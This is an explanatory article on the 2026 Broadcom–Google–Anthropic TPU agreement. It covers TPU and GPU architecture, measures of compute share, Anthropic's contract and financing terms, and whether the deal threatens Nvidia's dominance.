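# Does the 2026 Anthropic–Google–Broadcom TPU deal threaten Nvidia's dominance?

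## What are TPUs and GPUs, and how dominant was Nvidia before the deal?

On 6 April 2026, the American chip company Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs. It also said that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU computing from 2027. Reuters linked the news to a surge in demand from businesses looking for alternatives to the expensive graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. A debate followed over whether Nvidia's dominance was in danger.

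### The arithmetic behind AI

TPUs and GPUs both do the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and coding agents. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Google's paper on the first TPU, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), divides the work into training (development) and inference (production). Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished network for users.

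Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Stacking the lists for many tokens forms a table, or matrix. A layer's weights also form a matrix, so passing the tokens through the layer mostly means multiplying one matrix by the other. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of a weight matrix of 16,384 by 4,096, or about 67 million weights. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, which comes to about 134 million operations for that layer.

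The chip has to fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply anything. On a TPU v5e, an older, smaller chip, fetching that one matrix takes about 83 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about a third of a microsecond. A chip processing a single token therefore spends nearly all its time fetching weights. But it can use the same fetched weights for many tokens, and beyond about 271 tokens at a time, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. Larger matrices also increase the amount of arithmetic per byte fetched, because doubling the sides of two square matrices requires eight times the arithmetic to multiply them but only four times the data.

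Training processes text in huge batches and is usually limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Inference is often limited by memory speed instead, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips have to read the weights again for each token. In the textbook's example, a model with 200 billion weights is spread over 32 TPU v4 chips, and reading the weights alone takes about 10 milliseconds per token, however fast the chips can multiply. Serving many users together lets them share each read, but memory speed stays important, which is why both TPUs and Nvidia's AI GPUs sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

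### How a TPU multiplies

Google's engineers designed the TPU to read from its large on-chip memory as rarely as possible, because reading it uses much more power than arithmetic does (Jouppi et al., 2017). They arranged the multipliers in a systolic array, a square grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right with each clock tick, while the running sums move down.

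In a grid of four cells, the top row might hold the weights 1 and 2 and the bottom row 3 and 4, with 5 and 6 as the inputs. At the first tick, the 5 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 1 and passes the result, 5, to the cell below. At the second tick, the 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 3, adds the 5 from above and outputs the first answer, 23. During the same tick, the input 5 moves to the top-right cell, which multiplies it by 2 to get 10. At the third tick, the 6 moves to the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 4, adds the 10 and outputs the second answer, 34. The chip has done four multiplications after reading two inputs, without sending any intermediate sums back to memory. The next pair of inputs can follow directly behind, so the top-left cell can be used again at the second tick.

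*A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) shows that a grid of *m* cells takes √*m* steps to load the weights and 3√*m* more to multiply two matrices of the grid's size. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256, or 65,536 cells. By that formula, after loading the weights, it needed 768 steps to compute a product that contains almost 17 million multiplications. It could then process further rows of input without reloading the weights.

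A machine this regular needs little control circuitry. Control circuits took up just 2% of the first TPU's area, far less than in a CPU or GPU. But the design is also inflexible. Grids in recent TPUs measure 256 cells a side, and software has to pad any smaller matrix with filler, according to *Systolic array*, a reference entry by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. If a matrix is only 64 columns wide, three quarters of the cells do useless work. Having so little control circuitry also makes a TPU poor at calculations whose next step depends on the data, and it cannot run ordinary software at all.

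### How a GPU multiplies

GPUs started out as graphics chips and still work like them. A programmer writes the instructions for one thread, a single sequence of operations, and the GPU runs many thousands of copies on different pieces of the data. Nvidia's hardware groups the threads in bundles of 32 and holds more bundles than it can run at once, so when one bundle is waiting for memory, a scheduler can switch to another whose data has arrived. Threads can follow different branches of a program or do work other than matrix multiplication, so the same chip can be used to simulate weather or train a language model. Programmers write code for these threads in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, on which much AI software was developed.

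According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the GPU's flexibility puts it at a serious disadvantage, because for every calculation it must read operands from registers or shared memory and store the intermediate results there. Google's TPUs compete with Nvidia's GPUs, and its account omits the tensor cores in Nvidia's AI chips, which do nothing but multiply small matrices. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* puts these cores in the same systolic family as the TPU's grid. Nvidia's version does not keep the weights in place, so rows of input cannot stream past them indefinitely. But tensor cores work on small tiles, which SemiAnalysis gives as the reason that GPUs cope better with odd shapes. The difference is thus one of proportion, since a modern GPU is a programmable chip with many small matrix units inside it, and a TPU is a few very large matrix units with little else around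 them.

Google's engineers naturally favour the few large units. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) argues that two big processors are simpler to program than many small ones.

A longstanding worry about specialised chips is that AI methods may change during the two to three years it takes to design and deploy one. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was such a change. It made up 21% of Google's TPU work within 15 months of publication and 74% in 2026, yet the block diagram of TPU v2, a chip that predates the Transformer, still describes every training TPU since. That is good evidence that the chip design has lasted. However, Google develops its models and chips together and can adapt each to suit the other, so the evidence may not apply to an outside customer with code written for CUDA.

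Nvidia and Google also connect their chips differently. Nvidia links GPUs through switches, so any chip in a group can reach any other in one hop. Google links each TPU directly to its nearest neighbours, six of them in recent training chips, in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap round. Messages between distant chips take more hops, but each chip needs the same number of links however large the system grows. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, this makes TPUs much cheaper to wire together and easier to join in very large systems.

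### Who makes a TPU

The TPU is Google's design, but several other companies help make it. Google decides on the architecture and writes the software that translates AI programs into TPU instructions. Broadcom turns the architecture into a physical layout that a factory can produce, contributes circuits that move data on and off the chip, and sells Google networking parts. Its April agreements cover both the TPUs and the components for the racks that hold them.

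Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the processor and joins it to the HBM in a packaging process called CoWoS. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* names Samsung and SK Hynix as suppliers of the HBM from TPU v2 onwards. Nvidia does roughly the same work on its GPUs that Google and Broadcom share on TPUs, but it also relies on TSMC and the same few memory makers, so TPUs and GPUs compete for factory capacity as well as customers.

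Until 2026, TPUs and GPUs hardly competed as products for sale. Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and anyone else who wanted to use them rented time on Google's cloud.

### From the first TPU to the eighth generation

Google began developing TPUs because its planners projected in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force the company to double its data centres. Engineers designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. It was for inference only, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. TPU v2 followed in 2017 and could also train models.

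Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, was the one customers could get when Broadcom announced the deal. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, dates its general availability to late 2025 and interprets it as a shift towards inference because it was the first TPU with native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Using fewer bits per number lets a chip process more numbers per second, at some loss of precision. However, Jouppi and colleagues count Ironwood among Google's training machines, and Google markets it for both training and inference.

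On 22 April 2026, about two weeks after Broadcom's disclosure, Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the launch announcement by Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, attributes the split to the growth of AI agents, which magnify small delays because they carry out long tasks in many steps. Either chip can do the other's work, but less efficiently.

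| Chip | Year | Main purpose | HBM per chip | Memory speed | Chips in the largest pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training | 16 GB | 700 GB/s | 256 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | Training | 96 GB | 2,765 GB/s | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | Training and inference | 192 GB | 7,300 GB/s | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | announced 2026 | Training | 216 GB | 6,528 GB/s | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | announced 2026 | Inference | 288 GB | 8,601 GB/s | 1,152 |

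*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes separate chips for training and inference. The training chip has slower memory than Ironwood but can do more arithmetic. The inference chip has the larger and faster memory, and three times as much storage on the processor, so it can keep more of a long conversation there. Google also changed the wiring between chips. Many current models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, which may sit on any chip in the system, so the distance between chips matters. With 1,024 chips, the longest trip takes 16 hops in a wrap-around grid and seven in the new layout.

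Vahdat says Google's TPU 8t has nearly three times the computing performance of Ironwood per pod, at 121 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) against 42.5, but the first figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the second is for 8-bit. Gupta and Mugazambi say 4-bit arithmetic doubles speed, so the gain in 8-bit terms would be closer to 1.4 times. A developer whose model works acceptably with 4-bit numbers still gets the nearly threefold gain, because Ironwood has no native 4-bit mode.

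Vahdat promised general availability for both chips later in 2026. Google has since added two variants, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still marks all four chips as "coming soon".

### Counting computing power in H100-equivalents

Three measurable aspects of dominance in this market are a company's share of the computing power sold, its revenue, and its pricing power, which shows in its gross margin.

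Chips differ so much in power that measuring shares of computing power requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million Ironwoods therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts alone can be very misleading. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65% in number, to roughly 800,000, but doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

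Nvidia held more than 60% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would make Nvidia's part more than nine million. These figures are cumulative, covering chips delivered over several years, but they can change quickly. If capacity doubles every seven months, half of all the computing power ever delivered is less than seven months old. If Nvidia's share of new deliveries dropped from 60% to 40%, its cumulative share would fall to 50% within seven months.

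Nvidia sold the most computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the most at the end of 2025. Google held that lead because of its own TPUs.

The H100-equivalent is calculated from specification sheets and doesn't account for memory or software. This matters little for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, but a good deal for inference. For example, TPU 8t has about a quarter more peak 4-bit arithmetic than TPU 8i. If the same holds at 8 bits, TPU 8t would count as more H100-equivalents, even though Google built TPU 8i to serve users. The inputs are also uncertain because chip companies seldom publish unit sales, and most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in those for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. It leaves out the smaller chip programmes of Microsoft and Meta.

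Announcements of large deals, including Anthropic's, tend to use gigawatts instead, which measure the electric power the hardware draws. Each generation of chips does more computing per gigawatt. The figure also depends on whether it covers the whole data centre or only the AI chips, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the AI chips inside it.

### Revenue and pricing power

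Nvidia reported revenue of about $68 billion for the three months to late January 2026, its last results before the deal. About $62 billion of that came from data centres. Epoch AI finds that computing products have made up 80–85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, and networking equipment the rest. This implies that roughly $50 billion of the quarter's revenue came from GPUs and the systems around them.

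TPUs have no comparable sales figure. When Google runs its search engine or Gemini models on its own chips, no customer pays a market price for them, and Epoch AI values those TPUs at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Ranking by revenue therefore gives Nvidia a larger share than ranking by computing power. This may be why *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at over 80% in February, when Epoch AI's estimate was a little over 60%. MUFG did not state what it was measuring, so the two figures do not contradict each other, and neither is a safe baseline for the other.

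Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making its products, was about 75% in the January quarter. Few manufacturers can charge four times their production cost for long. Nvidia could because buyers who needed large amounts of AI computing had few alternatives, and its prices gave those buyers an obvious reason to want a second supplier. Gross margin is an imperfect measure of competition, though, because higher memory prices would lower it even if competition stayed the same. Competition can also lower the margin without changing market share, as when a customer uses an offer of TPUs to negotiate a lower price for GPUs and then buys the GPUs.

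## What did Broadcom, Google and Anthropic agree, and how firm is it?

Broadcom announced the deal in two paragraphs of its *Form 8-K* (2026), the form US-listed companies use to report important events between their regular results. The filing covers three arrangements, and only one involves Anthropic.

The other two agreements are between Broadcom and Google. Under a long-term agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply custom chips for Google's future TPU generations. Under a supply assurance agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031". Broadcom published no volumes or prices for either and did not claim to be Google's only partner on future TPUs.

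In a separate paragraph, Broadcom wrote that it, Google and Anthropic had expanded an existing collaboration. Starting in 2027, Anthropic would get access "through Broadcom" to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU computing, part of a larger, unspecified amount that Anthropic had committed to. Broadcom gave no end year for this capacity.

News reports often combined the two paragraphs. *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*, an item on an investor news feed, puts Anthropic's capacity "under a supply assurance agreement running through 2031". But that agreement is between Broadcom and Google and covers rack components. Anthropic has a separate TPU commitment, for capacity due between 2028 and 2031, which became public only in October. The equipment Anthropic gets through Broadcom comes on five-year leases. If each lease starts on delivery, Anthropic would keep hardware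 that arrives in 2027 until 2032.

### The condition in the filing

Broadcom warned that Anthropic's use of the new capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". It did not define success or explain who would be left with the hardware if Anthropic took less. The sentence could mean that the contract lets Anthropic scale back when business is poor, in which case the 3.5 gigawatts would be closer to an option than an order. Or it could be an ordinary warning to Broadcom's shareholders that a young customer might run out of money. The second reading fits better with the sentence before it, where Broadcom described the capacity as "committed", and with the lease terms that came out in October, under which certain missed payments can make much of the remaining rent due at once.

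Anthropic announced the deal the same day but was vaguer about its size, giving only "multiple gigawatts" from 2027, mostly in the United States (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement included no price or end date. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called the deal the company's most significant compute commitment to date.

In the announcement, Anthropic also reported that its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months. Anthropic said the deal was not exclusive. It would keep using Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner.

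Anthropic's revenue has since met any reasonable version of Broadcom's condition. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But compute took 58% of revenue that quarter, up from 48% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic made an operating loss. It mainly blamed a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. That is a good reason to expect Anthropic to use its TPUs when they arrive, because they would replace its most expensive capacity.

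### How the order grew

Anthropic was a large TPU customer before April. In October 2025 it agreed with Google Cloud to use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. In December 2025 Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of Ironwood racks. This was a new way to get TPUs, since the hardware came from Broadcom instead of Google's cloud. The racks may supply part of the October gigawatt, so adding the two deals together could count the same capacity twice.

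The April deal greatly expanded the TPU capacity Anthropic gets through Broadcom, and Broadcom soon raised the figures again. In statements in June and September 2026, it put Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts for 2027 and a further 10 for 2028. The 3.5 gigawatts that people debated in April is less than a quarter of that 15-gigawatt total.

Anthropic is also changing where it puts its chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which the company leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that partners run for it. The first opened in 2026. Anthropic commits to the buildings before the chips, so a data centre it leases today can take whichever chips are available when the building is finished. The building contracts are therefore weaker evidence of demand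 for TPUs than the chip leases, because Anthropic could fill the same data centres with GPUs.

### From gigawatts to dollars

To compare the deal with Nvidia's sales, we need to convert gigawatts to dollars. Broadcom has put the value of the chips and rack parts it sells at $20–30 billion per gigawatt, excluding buildings, power supply and cooling. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts comes to $70–105 billion.

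| Anthropic's TPU capacity | Period | Broadcom's content at $20–30 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 gigawatt | 2026 | $20–30 billion |
| 3.5 gigawatts, as announced in April | from 2027 | $70–105 billion |
| 5 gigawatts, the later figure | 2027 | $100–150 billion |
| A further 10 gigawatts | 2028 | $200–300 billion |

Broadcom's revenue from the April capacity would be between 1 and 1.5 times Nvidia's revenue in the quarter before the deal, which was about $68 billion, but Broadcom would earn it over a longer, unspecified period.

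The conversion doesn't account for timing, and other figures suggest that the money will arrive later than the table implies. After Broadcom's March results, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. At $20–30 billion per gigawatt, $42 billion pays for only 1.4 to 2.1 gigawatts.

Broadcom itself expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue from all its customers in fiscal 2027, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report from 1 October. Five gigawatts for Anthropic would account for at least $100 billion of that, leaving very little for Google and everyone else. The most likely explanation is timing. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so hardware it delivers in the last weeks of 2027 counts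 towards fiscal 2028, and some of the capacity "for 2027" may arrive even later.

### What Anthropic has signed for

Anthropic disclosed its contracts in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It filed the S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Three of the contractual commitments concern TPUs or Google.

| Commitment | Amount | Period | What could change it |
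|---|---|---|---|
| Leases of TPU equipment from Broadcom | about $161.2 billion, before interest | five years, with some capacity live in 2026 and more from 2027 | certain defaults, which could make much of the rent due at once |
| Minimum spending with Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | a serious breach by Google that it fails to fix |
| Additional TPU capacity, from Google and others | an estimated $125–150 billion | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | the amount delivered, how Anthropic deploys it, and pricing |

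The lease figure comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese business newspaper's summary of the original S-1. English-language accounts give a smaller figure. KSL and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) both report $125.2 billion for a five-year lease, as does other coverage that relies on Forlini. The $36.0 billion difference matches the size of a chip-leasing vehicle that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described in June. Under that arrangement, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic with Broadcom's support. The larger figure may therefore include this earlier lease, but only the matching amounts suggest this.

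The $161.2 billion in rent fits Broadcom's gigawatt figures. One gigawatt for 2026 and five for 2027 would cost $120–180 billion in total, at $20–30 billion per gigawatt. The match is rough because rent is not the same as Broadcom's revenue, but it suggests that Anthropic has signed leases for about as much hardware as Broadcom says it will deliver by the end of 2027.

On the published terms, the 10 gigawatts for 2028 look much less firm than the capacity for 2027. They would cost $200–300 billion on the same basis, but the additional TPU purchases come to at most $150 billion over four years. Other contracts may fill part of the gap. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) also points out that Anthropic left the additional TPU purchases out of its table of contractual obligations.

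The minimum with Google is the most clearly binding of the three. If Anthropic spends less than $121.3 billion, it has to pay Google the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that using less capacity than planned does not release Anthropic from the minimum. By contrast, either side can cancel Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX for Nvidia-based computing on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Sean calculates that the Google minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. Because the commitment is to spend money with Google, and Sean describes the contract as a hosting deal, it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as a price for TPUs.

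Anthropic and Google were still changing this contract in the autumn. The minimum was $114.5 billion in the first version of the S-1 and $121.3 billion a week later. An earlier press report had put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements, but the contractual minimum is much smaller and runs for more than seven years.

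The largest number in the coverage, $895.4 billion, is the total of Anthropic's signed purchase commitments and leases across all suppliers, most of it for compute and infrastructure. It includes GPUs, Trainium chips, buildings and power as well as TPUs, so it can't be used to estimate how much business Nvidia might lose. Totals from the previous week were far lower because they left out some contracts. Global Data Center Hub adds that several of the S-1's measures overlap, so adding them together is risky.

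### Broadcom as a lender

In April, Broadcom said only that the companies were talking to "operational and financial partners" about the deployment, but it had already agreed to provide a large part of the finance itself. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to repay a debt) from Anthropic. The contract took effect on 31 March, six days before the 8-K.

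Each quarter an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent for the leased equipment, and Anthropic can issue a note instead of paying. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes. They accrue 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, so $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.56 billion after five years. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%, which would bring the total to about $1.9 billion. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in a financing partner to provide the money.

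This lets Anthropic take delivery of hardware before it has earned enough to pay for itself, but offers much less protection in a crisis. KSL reports that Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately while limiting its use of the notes to pay them. Anthropic has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in relying on one company for both the hardware and the money to rent it.

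The partners Broadcom had mentioned in April became public on 26 October, when Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for a new company. The company will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. At $20–30 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy hardware for roughly two to three gigawatts, or most of the capacity announced in April. The companies did not say whether this lease is part of the $161.2 billion, so the two figures should stay separate.

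The new company is borrowing in two layers. Three banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which have first claim on the equipment if payments stop. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien loans, whose holders recover money only after the first-lien lenders. According to the banks' announcement, Broadcom is providing "residual value support", a form of protection against the equipment being worth less than expected, but only for an amount equal to the first-lien loans. Dina describes a broader commitment, writing that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults.

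Used TPUs could be hard to sell because few companies besides Google and Anthropic have ever run them outside Google's cloud. The resale market for Nvidia's GPUs is much broader. Broadcom has therefore taken on a risk that the banks did not want to bear alone. Blackstone's loan is better evidence that outside investors believe in the deal, since the announcement mentions no support from Broadcom for that loan.

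### Google's investment

Google is also financing Anthropic, mainly by buying its shares. Reports usually put the investment at up to $40 billion, but Google has paid only part of that. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement. The rest depends on conditions, and accounts differ on its size. Rijo found in the S-1 exhibits a further $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, which would bring the total to $40 billion. Zinner, working from the prospectus, puts the further financing at up to $20 billion.

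Anthropic can ask for this money until December 2030, if it meets conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and reaches targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can postpone the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. At the end of June, it had not drawn any of the money. Google may not own more than 14.99% of Anthropic unless it waives the limit, and any financing above the limit takes the form of interest-free notes.

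Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of shares at Anthropic's stock-market listing price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) noted on 10 November that the S-1 did not report any use of the option. Using it would reduce the later financing by up to the same amount, so the option does not increase the maximum Google could invest.

### Are the suppliers paying for their own sales?

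Critics see these arrangements as circular. Google buys Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic commits to spending a much larger sum with Google. Broadcom lends Anthropic money that Anthropic can use only to pay Broadcom. If a supplier funds its customer's purchases, its sales can grow faster than the customer's ability to pay. Its order book also becomes a poor guide to demand on ordinary terms. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it.

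The objection has some force, but supplier finance covers a minority of the payments. Broadcom's $42 billion is about 26% of the $161.2 billion of leases. Google's $10 billion of shares and $20 billion of further financing are about 25% of its minimum contract, or 33% if the higher estimate of its investment is right. Broadcom and Google had not provided most of this money by the autumn, and Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes to Broadcom before its listing. At 9%, the notes are too expensive to look like a hidden discount on the chips.

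Nvidia also finances its customers. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, argues that Nvidia has committed a massive amount of its balance sheet to this and that Broadcom has had to follow. If he is right, supplier financing makes both GPU and TPU orders a less reliable measure of demand, so it isn't a reason to discount only the TPU orders. It also means that companies selling AI hardware on this scale may have to compete on financing as well as on chip specifications.

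For the next year or so, Anthropic can pay without help from its suppliers. According to Sean, about $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its stock-market listing in November then raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Anthropic can afford the later payments only if its revenue keeps growing. More than $800 billion of the commitments fall due after those twelve months, some of them over as long as 20 years, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and more than half of that went on compute.

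## What did analysts, the press and Nvidia say in April 2026?

In April 2026, commentators had little information beyond Broadcom's two paragraphs and Anthropic's short announcement. The lease terms, the minimum spending with Google and Broadcom's loans became public only later in the year. Commentators therefore argued less about the contract than about two older questions, namely how useful TPUs are to anyone but Google and whether Nvidia loses a sale each time someone buys a TPU. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave his view some days after the announcement in a long interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang* (2026).

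### How share prices moved

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in after-hours trading on Monday 6 April, according to Yahoo Finance's *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips*. On Tuesday they closed 6.2% higher, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, 2.1% higher, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Trading Economics' *US Stocks Mixed Ahead of Trump's Deadline* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were down around 1% during the day.

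The war with Iran makes these moves hard to interpret. President Trump had threatened to attack Iranian power plants and bridges on Tuesday evening, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell as much as 1.2% that day, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/7/2026* (2026). The index recovered to close up 0.1% after Pakistan's prime minister asked Trump, in the last hour of trading, to wait two more weeks. Trump announced a ceasefire after the market closed, and the S&P 500 rose 2.5% on Wednesday, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/8/2026* (2026). Any measure of the reaction to the deal over several days therefore also includes the reaction to the ceasefire.

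Broadcom beat the index by about six percentage points, which is too much for Iran to explain. Some of the gain may have come from a good day for chip companies generally. Reuters' *Wall Street closes mixed, with signs of progress* (2026) lists semiconductors among the day's clear outperformers, and Intel gained 4.2% on news of its own. Alphabet's gain is weaker evidence because nearly all of it came later in the day, and the whole market was recovering by the close. An earlier edition of *Stock Market Update* had Alphabet up just 0.2% that morning.

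Even a clear gain for Broadcom is weak evidence about Nvidia, because Broadcom had also secured its work on Google's future TPUs. That is good for its shareholders whether those chips replace GPUs or add to them. Nvidia fell 1%, about as much as the S&P 500 and the chip companies AMD and Micron that day, so there's no sign that investors were reacting to the deal in particular.

Nvidia's shares moved much more on 30 April, when they fell over 4.5%. Ranasinghe reported in *Nvidia Stock Fall On Rising Competition From Chipmakers* (2026) that the fall came after Amazon said its in-house chip business was booming and Google announced plans to sell TPUs to selected customers for their own data centres. Wallstreetcn's *Tech Giants Surge AI Spending, So Why Did NVIDIA Drop?* (2026) pointed out that the big technology companies had just raised their AI spending plans, which would normally help Nvidia.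 Investors seem to have worried more about TPUs as a product for sale than about Anthropic's order. Competition may not have been the only cause, because Ranasinghe also mentions doubts about whether AI infrastructure spending can last.

### What Mizuho's estimates measure

The most widely quoted numbers of the month were Mizuho's forecasts of Broadcom's revenue from Anthropic, $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. *Broadcom Inks Twin Deals With Google and Anthropic* (Quinn, 2026) cites them from CNBC. The forecasts leave out what Anthropic pays Google, Amazon or Nvidia, and they don't estimate the value of the April deal.

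The 2026 figure can't include the capacity announced in April, which starts in 2027. It equals the $21 billion order for Ironwood racks that Broadcom disclosed in December. Accounts differ on whether the 2027 figure includes the new agreement. Oninvest's *Broadcom shares are on the rise* says Mizuho's forecasts include it, but Tom's Hardware dates them to just after Broadcom's March results, before the companies announced the agreement. If the earlier date is right, the $42 billion reflects what Mizuho already expected from Anthropic.

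The $42 billion is about 15% of what Nvidia would take in over a year at the pace of its January quarter. Nvidia would lose that much only if Anthropic would otherwise have spent the same money on Nvidia's GPUs and no other customer wanted them. Mizuho's own conclusion was that the deals "strengthen Broadcom's position", and it kept its buy rating on Broadcom's shares, according to TIKR's *Broadcom Stock Climbs 6% After Securing Google AI Chip Supply Deal*.

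### The case that the deal threatens Nvidia

Google had built TPUs mainly for its own use. In *Anthropic's Gigawatt-Scale TPU Deal with Broadcom Creates a Structural Advantage*, Burke (2026) argued that a customer with over $30 billion in annual revenue gave Google the commercial proof it needed to sell TPUs to other leading AI developers. Brendan Burke leads semiconductor research at Futurum, an advisory firm that works for many technology companies, including some in the article.

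Burke also stressed the years of joint engineering behind the deal. Anthropic has worked with Google since 2022, so it can tune Claude to the TPU's features while Google designs later TPUs with Claude in mind. Burke wrote that OpenAI can't quickly reach the same position, however much it spends on chips.

These two arguments are in tension. If Anthropic does well on TPUs because it spent years adapting to them, its success is weaker evidence that they'd suit a company starting now. Burke partly conceded this by quoting Futurum's own assessment that Google's service is aimed at "technical early adopters" with engineers to spare. The article is also more about Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI than about Nvidia's prospects, and if OpenAI can't copy that advantage, it would still be buying GPUs.

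Burke expected the order to help create the factory capacity it needs, because large commitments over several years give TSMC a reason to expand. Burke estimated that Broadcom might get 50,000 of TSMC's most advanced wafers a month by 2030, enough for about 12.5 gigawatts of AI chips a year at 48 wafers per megawatt. But Burke got the 50,000 by applying Broadcom's expected share of TSMC's 2026 revenue, about 10%, to the number of advanced wafers in 2030, so it is more an illustration than a forecast.

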